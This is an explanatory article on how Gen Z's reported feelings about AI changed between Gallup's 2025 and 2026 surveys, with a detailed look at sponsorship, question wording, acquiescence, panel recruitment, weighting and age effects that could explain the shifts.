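# How Gen Z's feelings about AI changed between Gallup's 2025 and 2026 surveys

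## What the two surveys reported

Gallup has twice surveyed young Americans about artificial intelligence (AI) for the Walton Family Foundation and the investment firm GSV Ventures, which both have a stake in education. The first survey ran from March 6 to 13, 2025, and the second from February 24 to March 4, 2026. Between the two, the share of respondents who said AI made them excited fell by 14 percentage points, the share who felt hopeful fell by nine, and the share who felt angry rose by nine. The share who felt anxious barely changed.

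| "Artificial intelligence makes me ..." | 2025 survey | 2026 survey | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Excited | 36% | 22% | −14 points |
| Hopeful | 27% | 18% | −9 points |
| Angry | 22% | 31% | +9 points |
| Anxious | 41% | 42% | +1 point |
| Curious | not asked | 49% | n/a |

The 2025 column comes from Gallup's *How American Youth View and Use Artificial Intelligence* and the 2026 column from Gallup's *The AI Paradox* (2026). Gallup published the changes for excitement, hope and anger but described anxiety only as steady, so the table's one-point change for anxiety is the difference between the two published percentages. News reports such as Axios' *Gen Z's fading AI hype* (2026) took the same figures from Gallup, so they don't independently confirm them.

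### What the percentages count

Gen Z, or Generation Z, means Americans born from 1997 to 2012. They were 13 to 28 years old at the time of the 2025 survey and 14 to 29 at the time of the 2026 survey. Gallup gives some results separately for K-12 students, the respondents still in school up to the end of high school. (K-12 is the American shorthand for kindergarten through twelfth grade. With nobody under 13 in either survey, these are middle and high school students.)

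Respondents rated the statement "Artificial intelligence makes me ..." once for each feeling, on a scale from "strongly agree" to "strongly disagree". Each percentage in the table is an agree share, the percentage who chose "agree" or "strongly agree". The columns do not add up to 100% because one person could agree that AI made them both anxious and excited. The agree share for anger rose from 22% in 2025 to 31% in 2026, so more of Gen Z reported being angry, although 69% of respondents in 2026 did not agree that AI made them angry. Agree shares do not measure how strongly each person felt, so the people who were already angry may or may not have become angrier.

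Excitement fell from 36% to 22%, a drop of 14 percentage points, or 39% in relative terms. People easily confuse the two measures. The press release for the first survey, Gallup's *Gen Z Is Using AI* (2025), describes students whose schools allow AI as "25% more likely" to feel prepared to use it after graduation than students whose schools do not. The figures were 57% and 32%, a gap of 25 percentage points, so the first group was 78% more likely to feel prepared.

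Both surveys were about generative AI. For the 2026 survey, Gallup defined it as technology that can create new content on a user's instructions, with writing, brainstorming and making images as examples. The 2025 report describes it more technically, as AI that finds patterns in large amounts of data and uses them to produce new text or images, and gives ChatGPT, Microsoft Copilot and Google Gemini as examples.

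### Gallup and its sponsors

Gallup and the Walton Family Foundation have surveyed Gen Z since 2023 in a series called Voices of Gen Z. They began by launching a research panel to follow the generation's views over time, and the launch announcement (Gallup, 2023) gave results on wellbeing, mental health and school. Only 17% of Gen Z said then that they had a lot of trust in large technology companies, so some wariness toward the industry existed well before the series covered AI. The series includes an annual survey, whose latest edition Gallup (2026) released on August 26, 2026, and separate reports on particular subjects. The two AI reports, released on April 8, 2025 and April 9, 2026, are among these separate reports, and GSV Ventures joined the foundation as a partner on both.

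The Walton Family Foundation and GSV commissioned the 2026 survey, according to The 74's *Gen Z increasingly skeptical of — and angry about — artificial intelligence* (2026). The 74, a nonprofit education news site, also receives money from the foundation and disclosed this at the end of the article.

Descendants of Walmart founder Sam Walton and Helen Walton lead the Walton Family Foundation, which works on education, rivers and oceans, and the family's home region in and around Arkansas. The foundation's *Building the Foundational Skills for Future Student Success* reports more than $220 million in active grants for reading and mathematics up to eighth grade, as well as long-standing support for charter schools and policy changes. The foundation also helps fund the Learning Engineering Virtual Institute, whose AI Lab builds AI tools for students, teachers and parents.

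GSV Ventures has a commercial interest in education AI. It invests in education companies (82, according to its *GSV Impact*), and one of its stated investment themes is the use of AI to speed up teaching and learning. Global Silicon Valley (GSV) also hosts a large annual education conference with Arizona State University. The 2026 conference opened in San Diego on April 12, three days after the report came out. Arizona State University's *ASU leaders explore AI, access and the future of learning* (2026) lists the impact of AI among the conference's main subjects.

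The sponsors' interests probably do little to undermine the percentages, since Gallup conducted the surveys and an investor in AI-based teaching is unlikely to have wanted a sharp drop in young people's excitement. Those interests show more plainly in the advice that accompanies the numbers. In 2025 Jason Horne, GSV's co-president, responded to the anxiety figure in the press release by calling for "real training, clear policies" and opportunities for young people to lead. In 2026, with anger up and excitement down, Gallup urged employers and educators to organize more structured and purposeful use of AI. The advice was much the same in both years even though young people's feelings had changed a good deal, which suggests that it does not depend heavily on those feelings.

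The foundation's publicity also varied in tone. Its main press release was Walton Family Foundation's *Gen Z Resentment Toward AI Grows as Adoption Stagnates* (2026), although resentment is not one of the five feelings Gallup asked about. A more positive notice of the same survey, Walton Family Foundation's *Gen Z Sees AI as Part of Their Future* (2026), came out the same day and leads with the 78% of students who think AI should have a place in the classroom. A third page from that day, Walton Family Foundation's *Guiding Gen Z Through The Age of AI* (2026), describes the generation in its introduction as "increasingly anxious", although the share who agreed that they felt anxious had risen only from 41% to 42%.

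### From near balance to a negative tilt

In 2025, good and bad feelings about AI were close to even. Among respondents, 41% felt anxious, 36% excited, 27% hopeful and 22% angry.

Gallup also grouped the 2025 respondents by the combination of feelings they reported. It found that 26% felt only excitement or hope, 30% felt only anxiety or anger, and 17% had at least one feeling of each kind. The remaining 27% agreed with none of the four statements. By our addition, not Gallup's, about 43% of Gen Z felt something positive about AI and about 47% felt something negative. Gallup published no such breakdown in its 2026 report, so the 2026 totals don't show whether the people who stopped being excited became angry, or whether they lost interest and other people became angry.

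According to Gallup's 2025 press release, 53% of Gen Z adults said AI made them anxious, compared with 21% of those still at school. The overall figure of 41% averages these two groups.

Between the 2025 and 2026 surveys, anger rose from last place among the four feelings to second, behind anxiety, while excitement and hope fell to the bottom. Anxiety's lead over excitement widened from five points to 20, and excitement went from 14 points more common than anger to nine points less common. In *Frustration, Skepticism*, an Education Week interview, Walsh (2026) asked Zach Hrynowski, a Gallup researcher and a lead author of the report, what was most surprising. Hrynowski pointed to the year-over-year changes, saying that feelings in 2025 were "kind of balancing" between nerves about a new technology and excitement about its possibilities, but that anger and anxiety were the most prevalent emotions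 in 2026.

Gallup measured four feelings in both years. In 2026 it added curiosity, which was the most common answer at 49%, but there is no 2025 figure to compare it with. It is hard to describe Gen Z as simply hostile to AI when curiosity was the most common answer and no feeling reached half of the respondents.

Opinions about what AI is good for mostly moved in the same direction as the feelings. The share who agreed that AI tools could help them work faster fell from 66% in 2025 to 56% in 2026. Agreement that AI could help them learn faster fell from 53% to 46%, and the share who expected AI to help them come up with new ideas fell from 42% to 31%. Critical thinking was an exception, as the share of Gen Z who expected AI to harm their ability to think carefully about information fell from 49% to 42%, which on its face is an improvement. Gallup described this concern as not significantly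 different from the year before, though it reported an equal seven-point drop for faster learning as a decline.

K-12 students, meanwhile, became more confident that they could use AI. The share who expected to know how to use it in daily life after high school rose 12 percentage points to 56%, and the share who thought they would need AI skills for further study rose from 47% to 52%. Students can expect to need AI and be able to use it while feeling less enthusiastic about it.

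### Use of AI stayed about level

Gen Z used AI at least as much in 2026 as in 2025, although their feelings about it had become more negative. In 2025, 47% used it at least weekly (19% daily and 28% weekly), and in 2026, 51% did (22% daily and 29% weekly). The share who never used it stayed at about a fifth, with 21% in 2025 (calculated from the 79% who reported some use) and 19% in 2026.

Gallup and its sponsor, the Walton Family Foundation, described the four-point difference in use differently. Gallup's *Gen Z's AI Adoption Steady, but Skepticism Climbs* (2026) described use as "essentially unchanged". The foundation wrote that growth had "slowed to a crawl", which assumes there was some growth. A difference of this size may be due to chance in who answered. On either reading, feelings about AI became more negative without any fall in overall use.

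Gen Zers who use AI more tend to be more excited about it. In 2026, 44% of daily users said AI made them excited, compared with 4% of those who never use it. But excitement fell over the year while use held level or rose slightly, so something other than use must have caused the drop.

### What a reader has to settle first

The published totals are clear enough, but they don't by themselves show whether Gen Z's feelings changed. A total can change because people change their minds, but also because the pollster asks questions differently or reaches different people.

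Comparing the two surveys depends on whether respondents in both years rated the same statements, in the same setting, with the same idea of AI in mind. The 2026 survey added curiosity to the list, and even a small change to a questionnaire can affect the answers to nearby questions. The comparison also depends on what people mean when they agree that AI makes them angry, and on whether this type of survey can distinguish a lasting feeling from a passing one.

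The 2026 sample was less than half the size of the 2025 sample, and everyone in Gen Z was a year older. Adults were much more anxious than students in 2025, so a different mix of the two could shift the overall percentages even if nobody's feelings changed. The four-point increase in use may be within sampling error, and it is unclear whether the 14-point and nine-point changes are safely beyond it.

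Even if the changes hold up, it would help to know whether they occurred across the whole generation or mainly in one part of it, such as adults looking for work or people who avoid AI anyway. It would also help to know whether other pollsters, with different sponsors and questions, found the same changes over the same months. Gallup asked Gen Z how AI made them feel, but explaining why the answers changed a year later requires more evidence than the percentages who agreed.

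## How Gallup asked about feelings and counted the answers

In 2026 Gallup offered five answers to the statement "Artificial intelligence makes me ...", with "agree", "neither agree nor disagree" and "disagree" between the two extremes. The 2025 chart of feelings shows only the percentages who agreed. Other agree-disagree questions in Gallup's 2025 report used the same five answers, so the scale probably did not change.

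### What the agree share leaves out

A single percentage is easy to compare from one year to the next, but it doesn't show how the answers were spread across the scale. The two groups in this table are invented. A chart of only the percentage who agreed would show both groups as 31% angry, the same figure as Gen Z in 2026.

| "Artificial intelligence makes me angry" | Group A (invented) | Group B (invented) |
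|---|---|---|
| Strongly agree | 4% | 20% |
| Agree | 27% | 11% |
| Neither agree nor disagree | 44% | 14% |
| Disagree | 17% | 20% |
| Strongly disagree | 8% | 35% |
| **Agree share** | **31%** | **31%** |

Most people in Group A are near the middle of the scale, and only 4% are strongly angry. In Group B, 20% are strongly angry, but 55% disagree with the statement. If "strongly agree" scores five points and "strongly disagree" scores one, Group A averages 3.0 and Group B averages 2.6. Group B is therefore less angry on average, even though it has five times as many strongly angry people.

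Counting only the respondents who agree can also hide how feelings changed over time. Excitement fell by 14 percentage points between the surveys. Respondents who no longer agreed that AI excited them may have moved only to "neither agree nor disagree", perhaps because the novelty had worn off, or they may now firmly deny it by answering "strongly disagree".

Anxiety may have grown stronger or weaker even though the share of Gen Z reporting it barely changed. In another invented example, 10% strongly agreed in 2025 that AI made them anxious and 31% agreed, while in 2026 22% strongly agreed and 20% agreed. The combined share would rise from 41% to 42%, as in the published results, although the strongly anxious group had more than doubled. Anxiety could also have eased with as little effect on the combined share. Because Gallup rounds to whole numbers, the one-point rise could be anything from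 almost nothing to almost two points.

Gallup charted all five answers for the 2026 survey but only the combined agree shares for 2025, so the "strongly agree" shares cannot be compared from the published results. CBS News' *Why are more young people angry about AI?* mentions a third survey due in 2027, which would allow that comparison with 2026 if Gallup charts the answers in the same detail.

The percentage of respondents who agreed that they felt an emotion shows how common it was, not how strongly they felt it. Gallup's 2026 report goes further when it calls curiosity "the most strongly felt emotion" of the five and describes negative emotions as having intensified. The percentages show only that curiosity was the most common of the five and that anger became more common.

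### One person can have several feelings

Gallup's 2025 figures allow an estimate of how many of Gen Z were both anxious and angry about AI. In that survey, 30% felt only anxiety or anger and 17% had mixed feelings, so 47% were anxious, angry or both. Separately, 41% agreed that they felt anxious and 22% that they felt angry. These shares add up to 63%, which is 16 points more than 47% because people who felt both are counted twice. By this calculation, which is not Gallup's, about 16% were both anxious and angry, about 25% were anxious but not angry, and about 6% were angry but not anxious. Nearly three-quarters of the angry respondents were therefore also anxious. The same method gives about 20% who were both excited and hopeful. Rounding could move each percentage by a point or two.

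Without the combinations of answers for 2026, the share of respondents who felt excited or hopeful can only be given as a range. In 2026, 22% agreed that they felt excited and 18% that they felt hopeful, so the share who felt at least one of the two was between 22% (if every hopeful person was also excited) and 40% (if none was). Even 40% is below the 2025 share of 43%, so the share fell regardless of how much the two feelings overlapped.

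Between 42% and 73% of Gen Z felt anxious or angry about AI in 2026, depending on how many people felt both. The 2025 figure was 47%, so the published totals do not establish that more of Gen Z had a negative feeling about AI in 2026. If nearly all the angry respondents were also anxious, the share with at least one negative feeling could even have fallen while anger rose by nine points. A middle case is more likely. If the same proportion of hopeful people were excited as in 2025, and the same proportion of angry people were anxious, then about 27% of Gen Z felt excited or hopeful in 2026 and about half felt anxious or angry. These are rough estimates, since the overlap may have changed.

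One possibility that fits the totals is that respondents with mixed feelings in 2025 lost their excitement but stayed anxious, while the new anger came from people who had previously felt none of the four emotions. In that case, the people who lost their excitement would not have developed a new negative feeling.

### Whether anxiety and anger are now the top feelings

Gallup's Zach Hrynowski told Walsh that "the most prevalent emotions are anger and anxiety". That is true of the four feelings in both surveys, which were the ones under discussion because the question was how things had changed since 2025. But curiosity was the most common of all the feelings Gallup measured in 2026, at 49%. Education Week edited the interview for length and clarity, so it may have cut a mention of curiosity.

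Curiosity is hard to classify as a good or bad feeling, because people can be curious about something they like or something that worries them. In 2026, 28% of respondents who never use AI said it made them curious, but only 4% said it made them excited and 2% hopeful, so most of the curious non-users were neither excited nor hopeful.

In 2025, 43% of Gen Z had at least one positive feeling about AI. If curiosity counted as positive, the 2026 figure would be at least 49%, and positive feelings would seem to have become more common instead of less, only because Gallup had added curiosity to the list. Comparisons between the two years therefore have to exclude curiosity, but a description of 2026 alone should include it.

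The choice of feelings also affects the answers because people agree with or choose things they would not have mentioned unprompted. Pew Research Center's *Writing Survey Questions* gives an example from a poll after the 2008 presidential election, which asked voters what issue had mattered most to them. When the economy was on a list of five issues, 58% chose it. When respondents had to answer in their own words, 35% named it, and 43% gave answers that were not on the list. Gallup's respondents did not have to choose among the feelings. Still, 31% agreed that AI made them angry, and probably fewer would have mentioned anger if Gallup had just asked how AI made them feel. The 27% who agreed with none of the four statements in 2025 may also have had feelings about AI that Gallup did not list, such as boredom, sadness or amusement.

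### The tendency to agree

Survey researchers have long distrusted questions that ask people whether they agree with a statement, mainly because of acquiescence, the tendency of some respondents to agree with any statement a survey presents. *Comparing Questions with Agree/Disagree Response Options to Questions with Item-Specific Response Options* (Saris, Revilla and colleagues, 2010) cites more than a hundred studies that have found this tendency and gives three explanations for it. Some people agree out of politeness, some defer to researchers who seem to believe the statement, and some take a mental shortcut, because it is easier to think of reasons why a statement might be true than reasons why it might be false.

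Researchers can detect acquiescence by giving opposite statements to two randomly chosen groups. In one experiment, half the respondents judged whether doctors "usually" discuss a treatment with the patient before deciding on it, and the other half judged whether they "rarely" do. Without acquiescence, the share who agree with the first statement should match the share who disagree with the second. If a larger share agrees with the first than disagrees with the second, some people are agreeing out of habit.

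The alternative is to ask about the feeling directly, for example "How angry, if at all, does AI make you?", with answers from "not at all" to "extremely". This would also show how strong the anger is. An agree-disagree scale measures strength poorly, as Saris and colleagues point out, because one person may choose "strongly agree" to express a strong feeling and another to express certainty about a mild one. "Disagree" is also ambiguous, because people who disagree that AI makes them hopeful may expect it to go badly or may hardly think about it.

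Saris and colleagues tested the same questions in agree-disagree and direct formats within the European Social Survey, a large survey covering many countries, and found that the agree-disagree versions produced answers of much lower quality. The wider evidence is less one-sided. In *Towards a reconsideration of the use of agree-disagree questions*, Dykema, Schaeffer and colleagues (2021) reviewed 20 experiments comparing the two formats. Four found more acquiescence with agree-disagree questions, and four found no difference or no consistent one. On validity, or whether a question measures what it is supposed to, three studies favored direct questions, six found no consistent difference and none favored agree-disagree questions.

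The problem is probably milder in Gallup's surveys than in much of this research, because Gallup's respondents answered on the web, while most of the European interviews took place face to face. Pew Research Center notes that acquiescence is stronger when an interviewer is present. But Gallup asked about several feelings with one set of answers, and Dykema and colleagues warn that a series like this may encourage people to answer with less thought. Someone who agrees every time is counted among the 17% with mixed feelings in 2025, and someone who picks "neither agree nor disagree" for every feeling is counted among the 27% with none of the feelings. Both groups may therefore include careless answers as well as real ambivalence and indifference.

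Asking the same question in both years removes most of this problem from the comparison. Let *a* be the share of respondents who agree with everything, and *t* the share of the others who truly feel angry. The published agree share is then *a* + (1 − *a*)*t*, which is higher than *t* in each year. If *a* stays the same, the published change is the change in *t* multiplied by (1 − *a*), which slightly understates the true change. If 5% of respondents agree with everything, the published nine-point rise in anger corresponds to a true rise of about 9.5 points among the rest.

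A change in acquiescence, a general readiness to agree, could create a false trend, but it would have to push every feeling the same way. To explain the whole rise in anger, the share of people who agree with everything would have to grow from 5% to about 16%. That growth would also have raised excitement from 36% to about 43%, but excitement fell to 22%. This is good evidence that acquiescence does not explain the trend.

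Pew Research Center prefers to have respondents choose between alternatives. Its *Young adults’ worry over AI continues to climb* is based on a question about whether AI makes people more concerned than excited or more excited than concerned. A forced choice reduces respondents' tendency to agree with whatever they are asked, but unlike Gallup's format, it cannot give separate percentages for anger and anxiety.

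Another source of error is the wish to give answers that other people approve of. Gallup allowed for this elsewhere in the 2026 survey by asking students how many of their classmates use AI when they aren't supposed to. Hrynowski explained to Walsh that students might not admit to doing it themselves. 41% said all or most of their classmates did. Respondents feel less of this pressure on the web than with an interviewer, and if it was the same in both years, it would have little effect on the change between them, as with acquiescence. But if disliking AI became more fashionable among young people between 2025 and 2026, some of the added anger could be feigned. The published results offer no way to measure that.

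### Question order and the addition of curiosity

An earlier question can change how people answer a later one, even if neither question's wording changes. In an October 2003 poll by Pew Research Center, 37% favored letting gay and lesbian couples enter legal agreements with the same rights as marriage. When the question came right after one about same-sex marriage, 45% did. Survey researchers call this a contrast effect, because the first question makes the answers to the second more different. An assimilation effect makes the answers more similar. In November 2008, 66% said that Republican leaders should work with Barack Obama, but 81% said so when they were first asked whether Democratic leaders should work with Republicans.

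The differences in these two examples, eight and 15 points, are about as large as Gallup's year-over-year changes, so the extra item in the 2026 survey, "curious", is worth some attention. Respondents rated each feeling separately, so they could agree with both "curious" and "excited". But in 2025, a respondent who found AI interesting but not thrilling had no better way to express that than to agree with "excited". If "curious" came first in 2026, the same person could agree with it and then disagree with "excited". This contrast effect would lower the share agreeing with "excited" even if nobody's feelings had changed. An assimilation effect would raise that share, because people who had just called themselves curious would be more willing to call themselves excited too.

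Gallup did not state in either report what order the feelings appeared in on the questionnaire, or whether that order was random. The order can't be inferred from the reports, because Gallup listed the feelings from most to least common in both years. If curiosity came last in 2026, it could not have influenced the other four for people who answered in sequence. If Gallup shuffled the feelings, curiosity would have come before excitement for only about half of the respondents, which would weaken any effect. Pew Research Center publishes the exact wording and order of its questions with every survey report, and warns that a changed context can call a trend into question.

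Adding curiosity to the list is unlikely to explain the whole pattern. It could plausibly have lowered reported excitement and, less easily, hope, but there is no obvious reason why rating their curiosity would make people more likely to report anger. The share of Gen Z who expected AI to help them work faster also fell, by ten points, and that question was not part of the list of feelings. The longer list could still have caused some of the 14-point drop in excitement. Gallup could have measured this by asking half of the 2026 respondents about the original four feelings and the other half about all five.

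Gallup worded the statement about feelings identically in both years, so its results are easier to compare than those of some other questions. For example, in 2025 Gallup asked workers for their opinion of "artificial intelligence in the workplace", while the published question for 2026 asks about "artificial intelligence" and mentions the workforce only in the answer choices. The rise in the share of workers who see more risk than benefit may be real, but it could partly reflect this small change in wording.

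People can also come to understand the words differently. Gallup's surveys were about generative AI, but the statement as published mentions only "artificial intelligence". One respondent may have thought of a chatbot for homework and another of data centers or layoffs, and the mix of these associations may have shifted within a year. Such a shift would mean that young people see AI differently, but not necessarily that they feel differently about the tools they use.

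### What it means to say that AI makes you angry

Psychologists distinguish anger from anxiety, though both are unpleasant. One common approach, appraisal theory, explains emotions by how people judge their situation. Anger typically involves blaming someone and being fairly certain that they did something wrong. Anxiety involves uncertainty about whether a threat will arrive or how to deal with it. Students may feel anxious because they can't tell whether AI will take over their intended career, and angry at an employer if they hear it has replaced its trainees with software.

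On this theory, if anger rose while anxiety stayed level, more young people could have begun to hold somebody responsible for what AI was doing. The survey can't confirm this because respondents, who were 14 to 29, interpreted "angry" for themselves, and some may have meant no more than annoyed. People also mix the two feelings in conversation. Psychologist Julie Lee told CBS News that young patients often bring up their anxiety about AI, and that many feel others are pushing the technology on them and expecting them to put up with it, which sounds more like anger.

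The statement also has no time frame, so "makes me angry" could describe a settled attitude or a reaction to something a respondent saw that morning. Individual moods tend to average out across a large sample, but the effect of an event that upset many people at once would not. Gallup collected the answers in little more than a week each year, so such an event could have affected the results. Two surveys a year apart cannot show whether the anger was building steadily or was unusually high that week.

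Gallup did not ask what or whom the anger was aimed at. Comments from young people suggest a wide range of targets. For *ai anxiety core 🫠*, The Up and Up, a newsletter on Gen Z, asked members of its community what older generations fail to understand about their experience with AI. An 18-year-old in Ohio was "mad at myself" for using it too much, while a 19-year-old in Pennsylvania hated AI itself for taking people's data, water and resources. Gbemi Odebode, whom CBS News interviewed at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, considered AI great for research but thought the companies behind it were pushing it on the public with little oversight. These are a few volunteers, so their comments don't show how common each target is.

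All three could have agreed that AI made them angry, and Gallup would have counted them the same way. Someone angry at themselves might use AI less, while someone angry at AI companies might support regulation but use AI as much as before. To tell them apart, Gallup would have to ask those who agreed a second question about who or what they blamed.

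## Who was surveyed, and whether the two years can be compared

Even with similar questions, the two years' answers can be compared only if similar people gave them. Gallup surveyed 3,465 people in 2025 and 1,572 in 2026. Most of them belong to the Gallup Panel, a standing group of US adults who take surveys for Gallup. The rest are teenagers whose parents belong to it.

| | 2025 survey | 2026 survey |
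|---|---|---|
| Ages | 13 to 28 | 14 to 29 |
| All respondents | 3,465 | 1,572 |
| Panel members (18 and over) | 2,005 | 877 |
| Came through a parent on the panel (18 and under) | 1,460 | 695 |
| Still in K-12 school | 1,460 | 656 |
| No longer in K-12 school | 2,005 | 916 |

The counts come from the methodology notes in Gallup's 2025 and 2026 reports. Parents supplied 42% of the sample in 2025 and 44% in 2026, so the balance between the two routes hardly changed. Both surveys took place at about the same point in the school year, before high school seniors had graduated. Gallup did not explain why the 2026 sample was so much smaller. A smaller sample makes the percentages less precise but does not by itself raise or lower them.

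In 2025, Gallup counted 1,460 K-12 students, the same as the number of people it reached through a parent. In 2026, it counted 39 fewer students than people reached through a parent, presumably because some of the 18-year-olds had left school. At the same rate, about 80 of the 1,460 in 2025 would have left too. Gallup may have counted everyone reached through a parent as a student in 2025, but in 2026 asked whether they were enrolled. That would make the student figures slightly less comparable, but would not affect the totals for Gen Z.

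### How people join the Gallup Panel

The Gallup Panel, started in 2004, has about 100,000 members, and people can join only by invitation. Gallup recruits them by picking home addresses at random (address-based sampling) or dialing random telephone numbers (random-digit dialing). Because invitations are random, Gallup can calculate how likely each household was to receive one, and a margin of sampling error has a clear meaning.

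Gallup (2022) put the typical recruitment rate for its panel at about 10%, and the typical response rate for a 15-minute survey of adults open for a week at about 40%. Multiplying the two suggests that only about 4% of the adults Gallup first approaches would answer a given survey, before accounting for members who have left. People under 30 leave the panel faster than average, as do Black and Hispanic members and those with no education beyond high school. Gallup tries to compensate by sending mailings to households likely to include a young adult and by paying more to groups that respond less. The average payment is about $5. These are general figures from 2022, and Gallup gave no response rate for either AI survey.

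A low response rate biases the results if the people who answer feel differently about AI from similar people who don't. That is plausible here, since young people who are fed up with technology may not want to join a panel that sends surveys by email. Gallup would then have understated anger in both years. But this would create a false rise in anger only if angry people had become considerably more willing to take part within a year, and there is no obvious reason why they would have.

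### Why random recruitment matters for young adults

Many polls of young people rely on opt-in samples, whose members volunteer through advertisements, websites or email lists, usually for a reward. Some volunteers click through the questions without reading them, or lie about themselves to qualify. In *No Easy Fix for Bogus Respondents in Online Opt-In Polls*, Mercer (2026) asked 11,114 opt-in respondents four questions to which the honest answer was almost certainly no. One in ten said they had visited the International Space Station, and 18% answered yes to at least one question. These bogus respondents were especially likely to claim to be aged 18 to 29.

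Opt-in polls can be badly wrong, especially about young adults. In one such poll in December 2023, 20% of Americans under 30 agreed that the Holocaust was a myth. When Pew Research Center asked a randomly recruited panel the same question for *Online opt-in polls can produce misleading results*, 3% of under-30s agreed. In a 2023 comparison, Pew also found that errors in opt-in samples were on average nearly twice as large for young and Hispanic adults as for the general population.

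Gallup's question about feelings would be vulnerable to this problem because it asks for agreement. Jenny Marlar, director of survey research at Gallup, writes that opt-in respondents give more positive answers on rating scales and say yes more readily than randomly recruited ones. In the 2023 Pew study, according to Mercer, 15% of opt-in respondents who gave their age as 18 to 29 answered yes to at least ten of 16 yes-or-no questions, many of them about uncommon characteristics, compared with only 1% to 2% of respondents in randomly recruited panels. An opt-in version of Gallup's survey would probably have overstated every feeling, and a change in the number of bogus respondents between years could have looked like a change in how Gen Z felt.

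Gallup sometimes adds opt-in respondents when a group is hard to reach, and it promises to disclose when it does. Neither AI report mentions any.

### How teenagers came into the sample

Gallup used to recruit children aged 13 to 17 into the panel but stopped in about 2012. It now contacts adult members who have said they have a child of 18 or younger at home. Gallup therefore reaches every minor in the sample through a parent, who can affect whether the teenager answers and what they say.

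Pew Research Center surveys teenagers in much the same way as Gallup but publishes more about its methods. For *Teens, Social Media and AI Chatbots 2025* (2025), the polling company Ipsos invited 3,516 parents from its own randomly recruited panel. The parents answered some questions themselves, and Ipsos asked their permission to survey one teenager, chosen at random if there were several. Both parent and teenager finished in 1,458 of the 2,067 eligible households, so 29% dropped out. In another survey of teenagers, Pew encouraged parents to let them answer on their own. Gallup did not state in either AI report how it chose between siblings, how many parents refused, or whether it asked parents to let the teenager answer alone.

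Refusals matter because the teenagers whose parents say yes may not be typical. *The Change From Passive to Active Parental Consent on Sample Composition* cites a meta-analysis of 11 studies in which 30% to 60% of young people took part when parents had to give permission, compared with 90% to 100% when young people were included unless their parents objected. Some studies that required permission had too few boys, older teenagers, members of ethnic minorities and students with low grades. Gallup can correct for gender and race, but it is unlikely to know students' grades.

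It is less certain whether teenagers answer differently with a parent nearby. Most of the evidence concerns behavior that parents punish. *Sources of Error in Substance Use Prevalence Surveys* cites several studies in which adolescents admitted to less drinking and drug use when a parent was present. Müller (2019), in *Capturing Multiple Perspectives in a Multi-actor Survey*, notes that this has happened even when teenagers filled in the answers themselves, so a parent can affect the answers without overhearing them. But Müller's own study, of German children aged 8 to 15, compared interviews with the same parent and child in years when the parent sat in and years when the parent did not. The parent's presence made no difference to how much the two disagreed about the child's problem behavior and quarrels at home.

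Hungarian data also suggest that teenagers are less deferential than one might expect. Róbert and Szczuka (2025), in *Satisfaction of Adolescents Aged 12–14*, compared a survey carried out in homes, with a parent in the house but out of the room, with one carried out in classrooms. Teenagers surveyed at home rated their home and family lower, and their school and classmates higher, than those surveyed at school. The two surveys took place in different years and used different methods, so the setting may not fully explain the differences.

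Telling a pollster that AI makes you anxious is much safer than admitting to drinking, so fear of punishment probably had little effect on Gallup's results. A likelier influence is that teenagers repeat what they hear at home. In 2026 Gallup matched students' use of AI to how often their parents used it, so the parents had answered at least one question about AI too. The 2025 report has no results from parents. If parents answered first in 2026, some may have talked about AI with their teenager before handing over the survey. This could only have affected the 44% of the sample who were reached through a parent.

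Recruiting students through their parents may also have affected the gap in anxiety that Gallup found in 2025 between Gen Z adults (53%) and K-12 students (21%). The adults had joined the panel themselves and were used to taking surveys, while the students answered at a parent's request. This difference probably explains little, if any, of the 32-point gap.

### Weighting

Even a well-drawn sample contains too many people from some groups and too few from others, because some groups respond more. Pollsters correct for this by weighting, which means counting some people's answers more than others'. If women make up half of the population but 60% of the respondents, the pollster counts each woman as about 0.83 of a person and each man as 1.25, which brings both groups back to half. To match several characteristics, pollsters usually adjust for one at a time and repeat the cycle until all the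 totals fit, a procedure called raking.

Gallup weighted the sample for its annual Gen Z survey, released in August 2026, by gender, age, race, Hispanic ethnicity, education and region. It took the targets from the American Community Survey, the Census Bureau's large yearly survey of households. It weighted the parents of the 14- to 18-year-olds in the same way.

In the two AI reports, Gallup disclosed only that the margins of sampling error account for weighting, so it must have weighted both samples. It very likely used the same characteristics, since the annual survey draws on the same panel and uses the same two routes. Readers can't confirm that or check whether Gallup used the same method in both years.

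Weighting does not correct for characteristics that are missing from the list, such as political views or interest in technology. By chance or because of who responded, the 2026 sample could have included too many people who avoid AI, even with the right proportions of each age, gender and race. The figures on AI use give a rough check, because such a sample should have shown lower use than in 2025. Use instead held level or rose slightly, so an excess of people who avoid AI probably does not explain the loss of excitement.

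### The same generation, a year older

Gallup raised the age range by one year in 2026 so that both surveys would cover the same birth years. This keeps new 13-year-olds from altering the results, but it also mixes the effects of being a year older with the effects of whatever else happened between the surveys. A 17-year-old who was excited about AI in March 2025 might have been 18, out of school and looking for a job a year later. If the excitement had gone, the reason could be something that happened with AI during the year, or it could be that life after school makes people warier of it.

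A pollster can remove ageing from the comparison by keeping the ages fixed and letting the birth years change, as Pew does when it reports on adults under 30. Gallup did this in Walton Family Foundation's *Voices of Gen Z Study* (2026), which tracks students' engagement at school from 2023 to 2026 and includes only those aged 14 to 19 in its trend figures for every year. Gallup mentions no such restriction in its AI report.

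Another approach is to consider whether ageing would raise or lower the results. Gallup (2025) did this when the share of students who felt prepared for the future rose from 46% to 58% in a year. In earlier years, high school students had tended to feel less confident than middle school students, so ageing should have lowered the figure, and Gallup ruled it out as the explanation.

The same argument doesn't work for feelings about AI. In 2025, Gen Z adults were more likely to be anxious than excited, while K-12 students were more likely to be excited than anxious. Ageing would therefore tend to make the balance of feelings more negative, which is the change the 2026 survey found. The direction of the change doesn't rule out ageing as a cause, so the possible size of its effect needs to be estimated.

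### How much a change in the mix could explain

The published figures on anxiety are enough for a first estimate. (The calculations that follow are not Gallup's.) Let *s* be the share of K-12 students in the weighted 2025 sample. The overall figure of 41% is an average of the two groups:

21*s* + 53(1 − *s*) = 41

This gives *s* = 12/32, or about 37%. Since Gallup rounds its percentages, the true share could be anywhere from 34% to 41%. In the May 2025 survey, 84% of students, 73% of adults and 77% of Gen Z overall expected a great future, which gives a similar share of about 36%.

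Gen Z covers 16 birth years. About one of them finishes high school each year, and no younger one replaces it. If all 16 are the same size, the student share falls by one-sixteenth of the total, or about 6 points, to 31%. If 21% of students and 53% of adults are still anxious, the overall figure becomes 43%. Anxiety would then rise by two points without any change within either group. The published rise was one point, so the shift from students to adults could account for all of it.

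For the other feelings, Gallup did not publish separate 2025 percentages for students and adults, but the 6-point shift in the mix of the two groups could have moved any total by about 6 points at most. The effect on a total equals the size of the shift multiplied by the gap between the two groups' percentages, and that gap can't exceed 100 points.

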